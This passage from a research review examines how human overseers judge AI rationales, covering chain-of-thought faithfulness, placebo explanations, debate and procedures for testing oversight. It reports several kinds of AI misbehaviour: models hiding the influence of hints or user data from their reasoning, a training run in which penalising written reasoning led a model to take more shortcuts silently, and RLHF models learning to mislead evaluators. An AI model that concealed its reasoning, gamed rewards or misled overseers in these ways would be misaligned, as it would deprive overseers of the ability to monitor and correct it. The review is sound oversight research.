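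Researchers wrote most of the placebo explanations in the experiments on purpose. A language model can produce one without anyone intending it, because it generates its reasons as text, and nothing guarantees that this text matches the calculation behind the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which a reasoning trace can be unfaithful:

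- Rationalisation: the model has already settled on an answer, and the trace only justifies it.
- Scaffolding: the model needs the extra computation that writing a trace gives it, but the words don't describe that computation.
- Hidden codes: the choice or order of words carries information that an ordinary reader can't see.

Researchers test for rationalisation by planting a hint and checking whether the hint's influence on the answer appears in the trace. They test for scaffolding by altering the trace and checking whether the model's performance drops as expected. They test for hidden codes by rewording the trace without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, it must have depended on the exact wording. According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer publishes results from a full set of such tests.

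An unfaithful reason can still be useful if the developer can check it. The coding agent may have chosen to delete the table because of an instruction in a file. Its statement that nothing uses the table would then be unfaithful, but the developer can still search the code for the table's name. If the statement is true, the deletion is probably safe, whatever prompted it. Similarly, a valid proof establishes a theorem even if the model found the theorem in an answer key. But a reason such as "this is the safest option" gives the developer nothing to check.

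Faithfulness matters more when the overseer wants to know something that a good argument can't show, such as how the model will behave in the next case or whether it is following instructions from someone else.

### Planting a hint

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer when given the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. The researchers checked the reasoning trace for any acknowledgment of that influence.

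*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When Chen and colleagues trained a model in a way that led it to exploit hints more often, it mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that encouraged agreement with someone's opinion (53.9%).

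Some newer models therefore do much better than the two in the 2025 study, but the figures depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. That difference is too small to explain the 50-point gap between the best and worst models, but models with similar scores could easily rank in a different order under another method.

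Which text the overseer reads also matters. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements in 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap further. Keywords are a crude measure, since a trace may mention a hint only to dismiss it. Still, an overseer who sees only the answer and its rationale may miss an influence that the trace would have revealed.

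### Hints that an agent finds for itself

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but agents also read emails, files and web pages. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hint's location matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on topics such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's political or ethical leanings. The models received this evidence either in the user's message or as the same text returned by a tool, as if they had looked up the user's emails or notes.

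When a model's answer matched the user's leanings, its reasoning trace was less likely to state a decision to tailor the answer if the evidence had come from a tool. This was true of all 15 models, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

In some cases, the model may not have admitted tailoring its answer because it had ignored the user's emails and had done no tailoring. Answers took the user's side only 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition, and each question had two opposing sides, each assigned to the user equally often, so many answers could have matched by coincidence. The researchers reduced this problem by using only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without the evidence, but this doesn't rule out coincidence.

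The result still matters for oversight because a monitor can't use an admission that is missing from the trace. When the AI judge GPT-5.6 Luna looked for tailored answers, access to the traces clearly helped it only if the evidence had been in the user's message.

Hint tests have other weaknesses. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an answer it had overlooked and then find a good argument for it. The trace would report the argument that decided the answer but omit the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a changed answer after a hint may be due to chance.

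Both objections suggest that hint tests can make models look less faithful than they are. But for some overseers, the hint that the model left out of its explanation is the most important fact. A developer would want to know that a coding agent had acted on a stranger's note, even if the agent then found good arguments for doing what the note said.

### Evidence that reasons are informative

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations help others predict what it will do. They asked 18 models for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, together with an explanation. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a similar patient who differed in one or two features. They made each prediction once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement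 that the explanation achieved:

Score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it would gain 9 of the 30 missing points and score 30%. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations contained information about how the models made decisions.

The researchers also tried explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer. These helped the predictors less, even when the other model was stronger. They partly serve as a placebo arm, because they were fluent and relevant but written without access to the first model's reasons.

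However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men, explaining that it preferred not to intervene when the same number of people would die either way. It chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes so that going straight would kill four women.

People may benefit less from such imperfect explanations than models do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) asked people to predict an AI's decisions using explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Only those with fully correct explanations clearly did better than chance. People with 85% correct explanations may have gained a little, but the result was too uncertain to tell.

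On this evidence, a model's stated reasons are not placebos on average. But some are worse than placebos because they support the wrong conclusion, and an overseer who sees one reason at a time cannot easily recognise them.

### Newer models

Developers have given mixed reports about their latest models. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that it is harder to tell what the model is doing by reading its traces. Google described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still found the traces legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal tests, but less of it in its more powerful models.

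OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor. Better base models can solve more problems without writing any reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, can also make it better at controlling what its written reasoning contains.

A model that doesn't need a reasoning trace to find its answer can more easily write one that merely justifies it. But Davies and Bearman point out that a model able to disguise its reasoning may not do so, and OpenAI says the two abilities it measured are imperfect guides to how easy a model is to monitor.

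### What happened when Google penalised written reasoning

If a trace reveals bad behaviour, developers may want to penalise the model for what it wrote. Google did this by accident in a small training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Taking a shortcut means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

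Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's traces during training. But features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% drop was in suspicious words, and the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed probably fell by much less. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If shortcuts became 26% more common, as their typical features did, it would have taken 126 by the end, 46 of them silently. Open shortcuts would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while silent ones quadrupled. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though the model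 was taking about a quarter more shortcuts.

In a comparable run in which the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that letting the penalty depend on the reasoning reduced the mentions. But it was only one small run, not part of any model that Google released, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

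### Training on approval

Raters can also teach a model to write persuasive reasons even if they don't penalise its reasoning traces. They reward answers that look right to them, and a convincing reason can make a wrong answer look right.

The invented acceptance rates from the three-arm example show why training might favour such reasons. Without a reason, raters approved 40% of wrong answers and 75% of right ones. With a placebo reason, they approved 55% of wrong answers. A model that gets a problem wrong can raise its chance of approval by 35 points if it finds the right answer, or by 15 points if it adds a placebo reason. On problems it can't solve, it can only add the reason. Training would reinforce whichever reasons raised approval most, so the model's reasons could become more persuasive than the placebo texts that researchers write by hand.

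Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models using raters' grades. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that, with an imperfect reward, models trained this way learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. The experiments tested the models on answering questions and writing computer programs.

To test whether the reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, but evaluators approved their work only slightly more often, or less often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less than with the imperfect reward.

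On the question-answering task, the models trained for correctness often gave unconvincing explanations, so many evaluators said they were unsure. Training for correctness may therefore produce good answers with explanations that don't help anyone verify them. But on the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the quality of the work more closely.

A reward for correctness also requires someone to know the right answer during training, and raters often don't. But researchers can train on questions with known answers and reward explanations for their effect on people's decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for the task of telling human writing from AI writing. The researchers collected people's decisions, trained a model to simulate them, and used the simulator to train a model to write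 explanations.

People who read these explanations were right an estimated 63.8% of the time. Five other kinds of explanation helped people recognise human writing, but none raised their accuracy on AI writing above 50%. Explanations trained on decisions that a language model made up also worked less well, which suggests that the simulator had to learn from real people's mistakes.

This is a promising alternative to training on approval, though 63.8% is a modest result when guessing would score about half. The method could also do harm, since a developer with a good simulator of people's decisions could train a model to give explanations that make people accept wrong answers.

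### What placebo reasons might cost

Whether placebo reasons are harmless may depend on how often the model is right. Suppose a coding agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong, and the overseer accepts them at the same invented rates as before. A false alarm is a right action that the overseer rejects.

| Oversight of 1,000 actions (invented figures) | Wrong actions approved | False alarms |
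|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 20 | 0 |
| No reasons | 8 | 245 |
| Placebo reasons | 11 | 147 |
| Real reasons | 7 | 98 |

With placebo reasons, people miss 3 more wrong actions and raise 98 fewer false alarms than with no reasons. Placebo reasons therefore do more harm than good only if a missed error is more harmful than about 33 false alarms (98 ÷ 3). If each false alarm wastes ten minutes, a missed error would have to waste nearly five and a half hours of work. That is far more than a badly named file would waste and far less than a deleted customer database would.

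The break-even point depends on how often the model is wrong:

Break-even = (right actions ÷ wrong actions) × (rise in approval of right actions ÷ rise in approval of wrong actions)

Here it is 49 × (10 ÷ 15), or about 32.7 false alarms. If 200 of the 1,000 actions were wrong, it would be about 2.7. Placebo reasons therefore look more attractive as a model improves, although the remaining mistakes may also be more serious.

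But if missed errors do little harm, the company may not need an overseer at all. Compared with approving everything, oversight with placebo reasons stops 9 more wrong actions but causes 147 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than about 16 times as harmful as a false alarm. Placebo reasons are the best of the first three options in the table only when a missed error is between 16 and 33 times as harmful, and the range is narrower if the overseer's time is counted. Real reasons lead to fewer missed errors and fewer false alarms than placebo reasons, so they are better whatever the relative harm.

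These calculations assign the same average harm to every mistake. An agent's actions range from reading a file to wiping a server, so the same kind of reason could save time on routine steps but be dangerous on the few that nobody can undo.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

The acceptance rates in this example are invented because none of the experiments measured how placebo reasons affect professional overseers at work. There are good arguments for expecting either a weaker or a stronger effect there than in the laboratory.

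Expertise should help, because sham explanations tended to fail when readers could immediately see what a good reason looked like. An experienced engineer can judge a database plan better than a volunteer can judge a hotel review, and can also run tests, look at the code and learn over time which mistakes a particular model makes. But expertise in a field doesn't guarantee insight into the model, and even people with a background in IT felt that placebo explanations helped them understand the nutrition app.

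Professionals are also accountable for their decisions, which could reduce overreliance. Higher pay for correct answers did so in the maze experiments, and an engineer whose mistake takes down a company's website has much more at stake than the participants did. But accountability could also make a stated reason more attractive, because someone who expects blame for a bad approval may welcome a sentence that makes it look defensible, such as "the agent confirmed that nothing used the table".

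Repetition probably makes the effect stronger, as Langer and colleagues predicted for scripts. Most experiments also included far more mistakes than a good model makes. When 2% of proposed actions are wrong, an overseer sees 49 good ones for every bad one and has little reason to stay alert. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers shows how poorly people can catch rare mistakes when they approve requests one after another, though it didn't compare reasons.

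A heavy workload has a similar effect, because an overseer with two minutes per proposal can read the reason but may not have time to check it. Choplin and Stark made the same point about home loan borrowers.

Oversight is harder when the model is more capable than its overseer. An expert may then be in the same position as most participants in the exam-question study, who couldn't easily solve the problems themselves and had little to judge except the model's reasons.

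Specialists who review a few important plans a week, and have time to test them, are probably less vulnerable to placebo explanations than the volunteers in the experiments, while raters who grade hundreds of answers at the edge of their knowledge are probably more vulnerable. The raters' mistakes also affect the model, because their grades are used to train it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Among other things, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

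The EU has postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Ordinary coding assistants and the grading of answers for training usually do not count as high-risk, so Article 14 does not cover most of the oversight in the examples above.

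Where it does apply, awareness may not be enough, because the study of health statements suggested that people can notice that an explanation is poor and still follow the AI's verdict. A provider might add a reason to every output to help overseers interpret it. If those reasons are placebos, they could increase the automation bias that overseers must guard against. Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors.

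## Ways to make overseers judge the answer and not the explanation

Even overseers who know about automation bias usually see an AI's answer and its reasons together before deciding. Researchers have tried changing this procedure by delaying the AI's advice, asking people questions about it, putting evidence next to it, splitting the task into parts, or adding a second model's argument for the other side. Any of these changes could simply make people reject more advice, so they should be judged by whether people get better at telling right advice from wrong. Only one of the experiments below included anything like a placebo explanation. The others test whether a procedure helps people resist wrong advice in general.

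### Deciding before seeing the advice

Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. Such devices are called cognitive forcing functions, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted them for AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave good advice on 75% of the meals. On the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrates.

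In the ordinary designs, people saw the advice immediately, with an explanation that estimated how much each replacement would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. The researchers compared these with three forcing designs:

- On demand: the advice and explanation appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- Update: the person chose without help, then saw the advice and could change the choice.
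- Wait: the advice and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove. The rates for following correct advice are calculated from the study's other figures, so those rates and the discrimination scores are approximate.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
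| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed right advice | – | 72% | 67% |
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Discrimination, in points | – | 8 | 19 |

Forcing people to think first made them more selective about the AI's advice, not just more sceptical of it. They followed wrong advice 16 points less often and right advice only about 5 points less often. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the small loss on right advice nearly cancelled the large gain on wrong advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Even with forcing, people did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI.

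The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user ratings could easily choose the wrong one.

The evidence that forcing helps some people less than others is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues also report that it helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, which was true for getting both ingredients right. For picking the ingredient to remove, the gain was similar in both groups (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

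Deciding before consulting the AI works only if the overseer can form a view without it. Someone who can't solve an exam problem will only be guessing, and a guess gives them little reason to resist a fluent argument.

In many laboratory studies, people answer before they see the advice. If deciding first reduces overreliance, these studies probably underestimate overreliance among overseers who see the AI's answer straight away.

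### Asking what a plan assumes

A developer can't easily decide first when an AI agent proposes a long plan, because they would have to do most of the work themselves to write a rival plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter form of forcing for such plans. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

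After a first look at the plan and draft, one group chose a step and said what the AI had assumed in proposing it. A second group picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the error.

People who had considered the plan's assumptions overlooked errors least often, and people who had answered the "what if" question overlooked them most often (p = 0.008). Neither group differed significantly from the group with no question, so the experiment suggests that asking about assumptions is better than asking "what if", but not that either is better than asking nothing. The assumptions group also rejected the fewest sound plans, which would mean they were better at telling sound plans from flawed ones and not just more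 cautious, but this difference was not significant.

The study's regression analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite order, with the assumptions group less accurate (33%) than the group with no question (52%) and the "what if" group (58%). Ghosh and colleagues describe this as consistent with their main result.

One possible explanation is that the regression counted wrong judgments instead of right ones. The regression also reverses another finding, that people did worse on plans with errors than on plans without. If the coding was reversed, the assumptions group was right about 67% of the time and the group with no question 48%, a substantial benefit. The paper doesn't say that it was reversed, so the result is hard to rely on.

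The assumptions question may also have helped by giving people ideas, since they chose from a list GPT-4o had written. An overseer who has to think of the assumptions alone might do worse. Participants rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either one, but answering both did not significantly reduce overreliance.

### Evidence next to the verdict

A company could give people the material they need to judge an AI's answer directly, instead of asking them to think harder about its reasons. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two evidence documents by clicking boxes beside the verdict, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

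One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of what had made the AI more or less certain, and a third read only a sentence such as "The AI system has judged this claim to be False, with 31% certainty." The researchers call this third condition "no explanation", but the sentence repeated the verdict and certainty already shown on the screen, so it was in effect a placebo explanation.

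| What people read | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Discrimination, in points | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated verdict (placebo) | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 | 55% |

When people could open the evidence with one click, real explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted the verdicts, and all three groups were almost equally good at telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones. People still said they had used the placebo in 34% of their decisions, and they rated its usefulness at 4.70 out of 7, compared with 5.12 for the explanation of the verdict.

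Far fewer people opened every document when they had a real explanation, presumably because they felt it had told them enough. Reading less saves time when the explanation is accurate, but it also removes the check that would reveal an inaccurate one.

Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped. It does show that people will look at evidence when it is easy to reach. Across all groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. By contrast, most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never followed a link to a source. The difference may come from the layout, since the documents here opened in the same window, but the tasks also differed.

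An early trial by Warren and colleagues may be the most useful part of their study for anyone designing an oversight procedure. They asked a few testers whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit, and the testers often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers wanted to study how people use AI advice, so they changed the question to whether to use the verdict and added a five-minute limit. But reading the evidence and ignoring the explanation may be the right behaviour for an overseer, so the original version is worth testing properly.

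Evidence can also become a cue for reliability. The researchers withheld the sources' names, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. An AI that chooses which documents to show could also leave out the one that contradicts its answer.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun, one of the researchers, includes the same experiment as a chapter. The thesis's finding that explanations didn't change people's confidence comes from the same 208 people, so it isn't separate evidence.

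### Splitting the task

A large question may be easier to oversee in pieces. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of helping people with questions on which GPT-5-mini had little confidence. Some people saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Others got the question split into subtasks, nearly nine on average. GPT-5-mini proposed an answer to each subtask, and people had to supply their own where its confidence was low. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

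| Correct answers | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the top two answers helped people when the model was right (a gain of 17.4 points, p = 0.006) but not significantly when it was wrong (5.3 points, p = 0.21). A rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference between these gains, so it is uncertain whether they really differ. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They still tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

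Subtasks didn't produce this imbalance, but they produced no significant gain. Xu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less because they worked on the subtasks without seeing its answers, but they also describe an interface that displayed the AI's answer to each subtask.

The subtask method got all 17 questions wrong that asked people to judge from a transcript whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini had divided up the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never made the assistant's behaviour a subtask. Without these 17 questions, accuracy would have risen from about 25% with no help to 31% with subtasks. Excluding them after seeing the results favours the method, but the increase suggests that splitting a question can help when the subtasks together cover the original question.

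The overseer, or at least someone other than the model under review, should decide how to split the task. If a coding agent divides its own plan into subtasks, a developer could approve each one without asking whether the agent should delete a table at all. The developer should also make the final decision, which the model made in this experiment.

### Why one adviser is like a one-sided rationale

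Debate is a more ambitious remedy, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge can question a single model that argues for an answer the researchers assigned. The assigned answer is right about half of the time.

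The single adviser is in the same position as a model that writes a reason for whatever answer it has given. Suppose it argues for answer A. The argument should change the judge's mind only as far as this formula allows:

Odds that A is right, after the argument = odds before × (chance of such an argument if A is right ÷ chance of such an argument if A is wrong)

If the adviser can argue equally well for right and wrong answers, the fraction is 1 and the odds should not change. A judge who becomes more confident anyway is responding to the form of the argument. If wrong answers lead to weaker arguments, the fraction is above 1 and the argument is informative, but the judge has to spot the weakness alone. In a debate, a second model is assigned to point it out. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly.

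Early results on debate depended on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. According to the review of the field in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in this situation. Without such private information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

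Khan and colleagues also varied the strength of the single adviser. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, so the judges' accuracy fell, according to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). If one-sided rationales work the same way, they could become more misleading as models improve.

### Debate with human judges

Two recent experiments tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views. Carro and colleagues used little-known scientific and technological developments, and chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Their debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

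| Correct judgments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The COVID-19 experiment is the clearer of the two. The groups started at similar levels, and people who saw a debate ended 10 points ahead of those who had a single adviser (p < 0.01). The single adviser tended to make people more confident whether they were right or wrong, as a presence effect would.

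In the science experiment, accuracy rose by 16 points with debate (p = 0.028) and did not rise with a single adviser. But the debate group started 10 points lower than the single-adviser group, and below the 50% expected from guessing. Its final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing (p is about 0.15 for the 92 judges that the percentages imply) or than the single-adviser group's 48.8% (p is about 0.24). Taken at face value, the final scores imply discrimination of about 15 points after debate and roughly zero with a single adviser.

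Combining several people's judgments seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Individual judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. A company could accept judgments that meet that standard and send the rest to an expert, but this would be expensive because only 28% met it.

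Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. A company that replaces human judges with AI judges can't assume that debate will still help.

These comparisons also put the single adviser at a disadvantage, because the researchers make it argue for a wrong answer half the time. In ordinary use, a model argues for the answer it has chosen, which is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested this more realistic case with 192 people and a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions. Everyone could talk to the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers.

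Reading both arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Forcing had a similar effect with meals, as did two-sided explanations with exam questions. Recchia and colleagues argue that an oversight procedure should at least beat accepting the model's answer every time, which would have been right 75% of the time here. But this standard counts all errors equally, and an overseer who cares mostly about catching rare, serious mistakes might accept lower overall accuracy.

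Their second study also shows a limit of asking people to find their own evidence. After researching a model's answers online, people became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

Debate can also be part of training. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work in which training models through debate led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) than a standard method that uses AI feedback. They also cite work in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. An objection can be as empty as a placebo explanation, so a judge who rewards any objection would teach models to write empty ones.

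### Reasons that are cheap to check

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the AI's top two answers helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people one specific claim to look for in a long text. When checking was tedious, people used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. This fits the results of the maze experiments.

A reason is easy to check if it makes a claim that could be false and testing that claim takes much less work than solving the problem again. The coding agent's statement that nothing uses the old table meets both conditions. A company could rule out empty explanations by requiring every reason to come with a check, such as a test, a proof or a quotation. A person would still have to use some judgment with each of these.

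Software tests are the most familiar example. The developer or a separate program should run them, because an agent's report that the tests passed is only another rationale. Tests also cover only the cases someone thought of, so an agent can pass them by taking a shortcut.

A formal proof covers every case that its theorem describes. A program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the rules, so overseers don't have to rely on a prose explanation. But someone still has to check that the theorem covers everything the program must do. If it states only that the program never deletes a customer's record, and the company also needs the program never to reveal one, even a perfect proof will not cover the second requirement.

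For claims about documents, the model can give an exact quotation and its location. A program can then confirm that the words are there, which would catch the invented references that raised trust as much as valid ones in Li and Aral's experiment. But the program can't confirm that the passage supports the claim. In Warren and colleagues' study, one explanation correctly quoted the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as evidence for a claim about windmills, but the full sentence denied that a professor had ever said so.

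The value of a check depends on how often the agent is wrong. If 2% of an agent's actions are wrong and each missed error wastes five hours, a check that catches every error is worth at most six minutes of the overseer's time per action. People will skip longer checks, often with good reason. Automatic checks can run on every action and leave the overseer more time for questions that only a person can answer.

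A reason that passes a check can still be unfaithful. None of these experiments tested whether overseers catch more errors when given tests, proofs or located quotations than when given placebo explanations, so the case for these aids rests mostly on the maze experiments and common sense.

### Which remedy for which failure

Overseers who accept answers too quickly need a delay, while those who can't evaluate the answer need evidence or an opponent's argument.

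| Failure | Remedy | Effect on discrimination | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer accepts the answer before forming a view | Decide first, or delay the advice | About 11 points better with meals, but accuracy unchanged | The overseer must be able to judge without the AI |
| The overseer skims a plausible plan | Ask what the plan assumes | Unclear, because two analyses conflict | Someone has to write good questions |
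| The explanation replaces checking | Put the evidence beside the answer and ask about the claim itself | Not tested against having no evidence | The AI may choose the evidence |
| The question is too large to judge at once | Split it into subtasks | No significant gain | The split can leave out the main question |
| A one-sided argument hides the objections | Debate between two models | Better than one adviser for COVID-19 claims, uncertain for science topics | More to read, and objections can be empty |
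| The overseer can't tell whether a reason is true | Tests, proofs and quotations with locations | Less overreliance when checking was easy in mazes, otherwise untested | A check may pass without settling the real question |

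## How to test an oversight procedure with placebo rationales

An organisation can't rely on asking its overseers whether they catch mistakes to find out if they do. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the basic checks but had a hidden defect. People fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

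*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most published experiments use artificial checking tasks, so they are only a rough guide to how a particular team will perform. An organisation could instead test its own overseers with placebo rationales. The trial proposed here draws on methods in the literature but is not an established procedure.

### Four versions of the same case

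The organisation first collects actions that a model has proposed and that it now knows to be right or wrong, such as old database changes. It then assigns each overseer at random to one of four arms, which add a second kind of placebo to the three-arm design:

- No rationale: the overseer sees only the proposed action.
- Empty rationale: the overseer also reads something like "This change is the appropriate step for the task."
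- Another case's rationale: the overseer reads what the model wrote about a similar action.
- The model's own rationale: the overseer reads what the model wrote about this action.

Each overseer reviews 40 actions, 30 right and 10 wrong, and approves or rejects each one. The organisation draws the actions at random from a shared pool so that no arm systematically gets easier cases.

Showing everyone a mixture of all four versions would take fewer people. But someone who has just read an empty rationale may be more suspicious of the next one, even if it is real. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) show in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that switching an algorithm's help on and off from case to case can bias results when people adapt to it. Only 51 of the 274 trials in their review dealt with this adaptation.

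A single session also can't show how people treat rationales after months of reading them. Wang and Baiocchi suggest introducing and withdrawing the help at different times for different people, which would let an organisation compare newcomers with people who are used to it.

### Finding wrong cases and matching the texts

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) explains how to make test cases: establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy, and introduce one known error. This works well in the first three arms but causes a problem in the fourth. The rationale the model wrote for the original action may contradict the altered action, and a new rationale written on request would not be one the model gave while making a mistake.

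Most of the wrong cases should therefore be mistakes the model really made, with the rationales it gave at the time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record the defects in AI-generated work, how serious they were and whether a person had reviewed the work. Such a record would supply suitable cases, but only those where somebody noticed the mistake.

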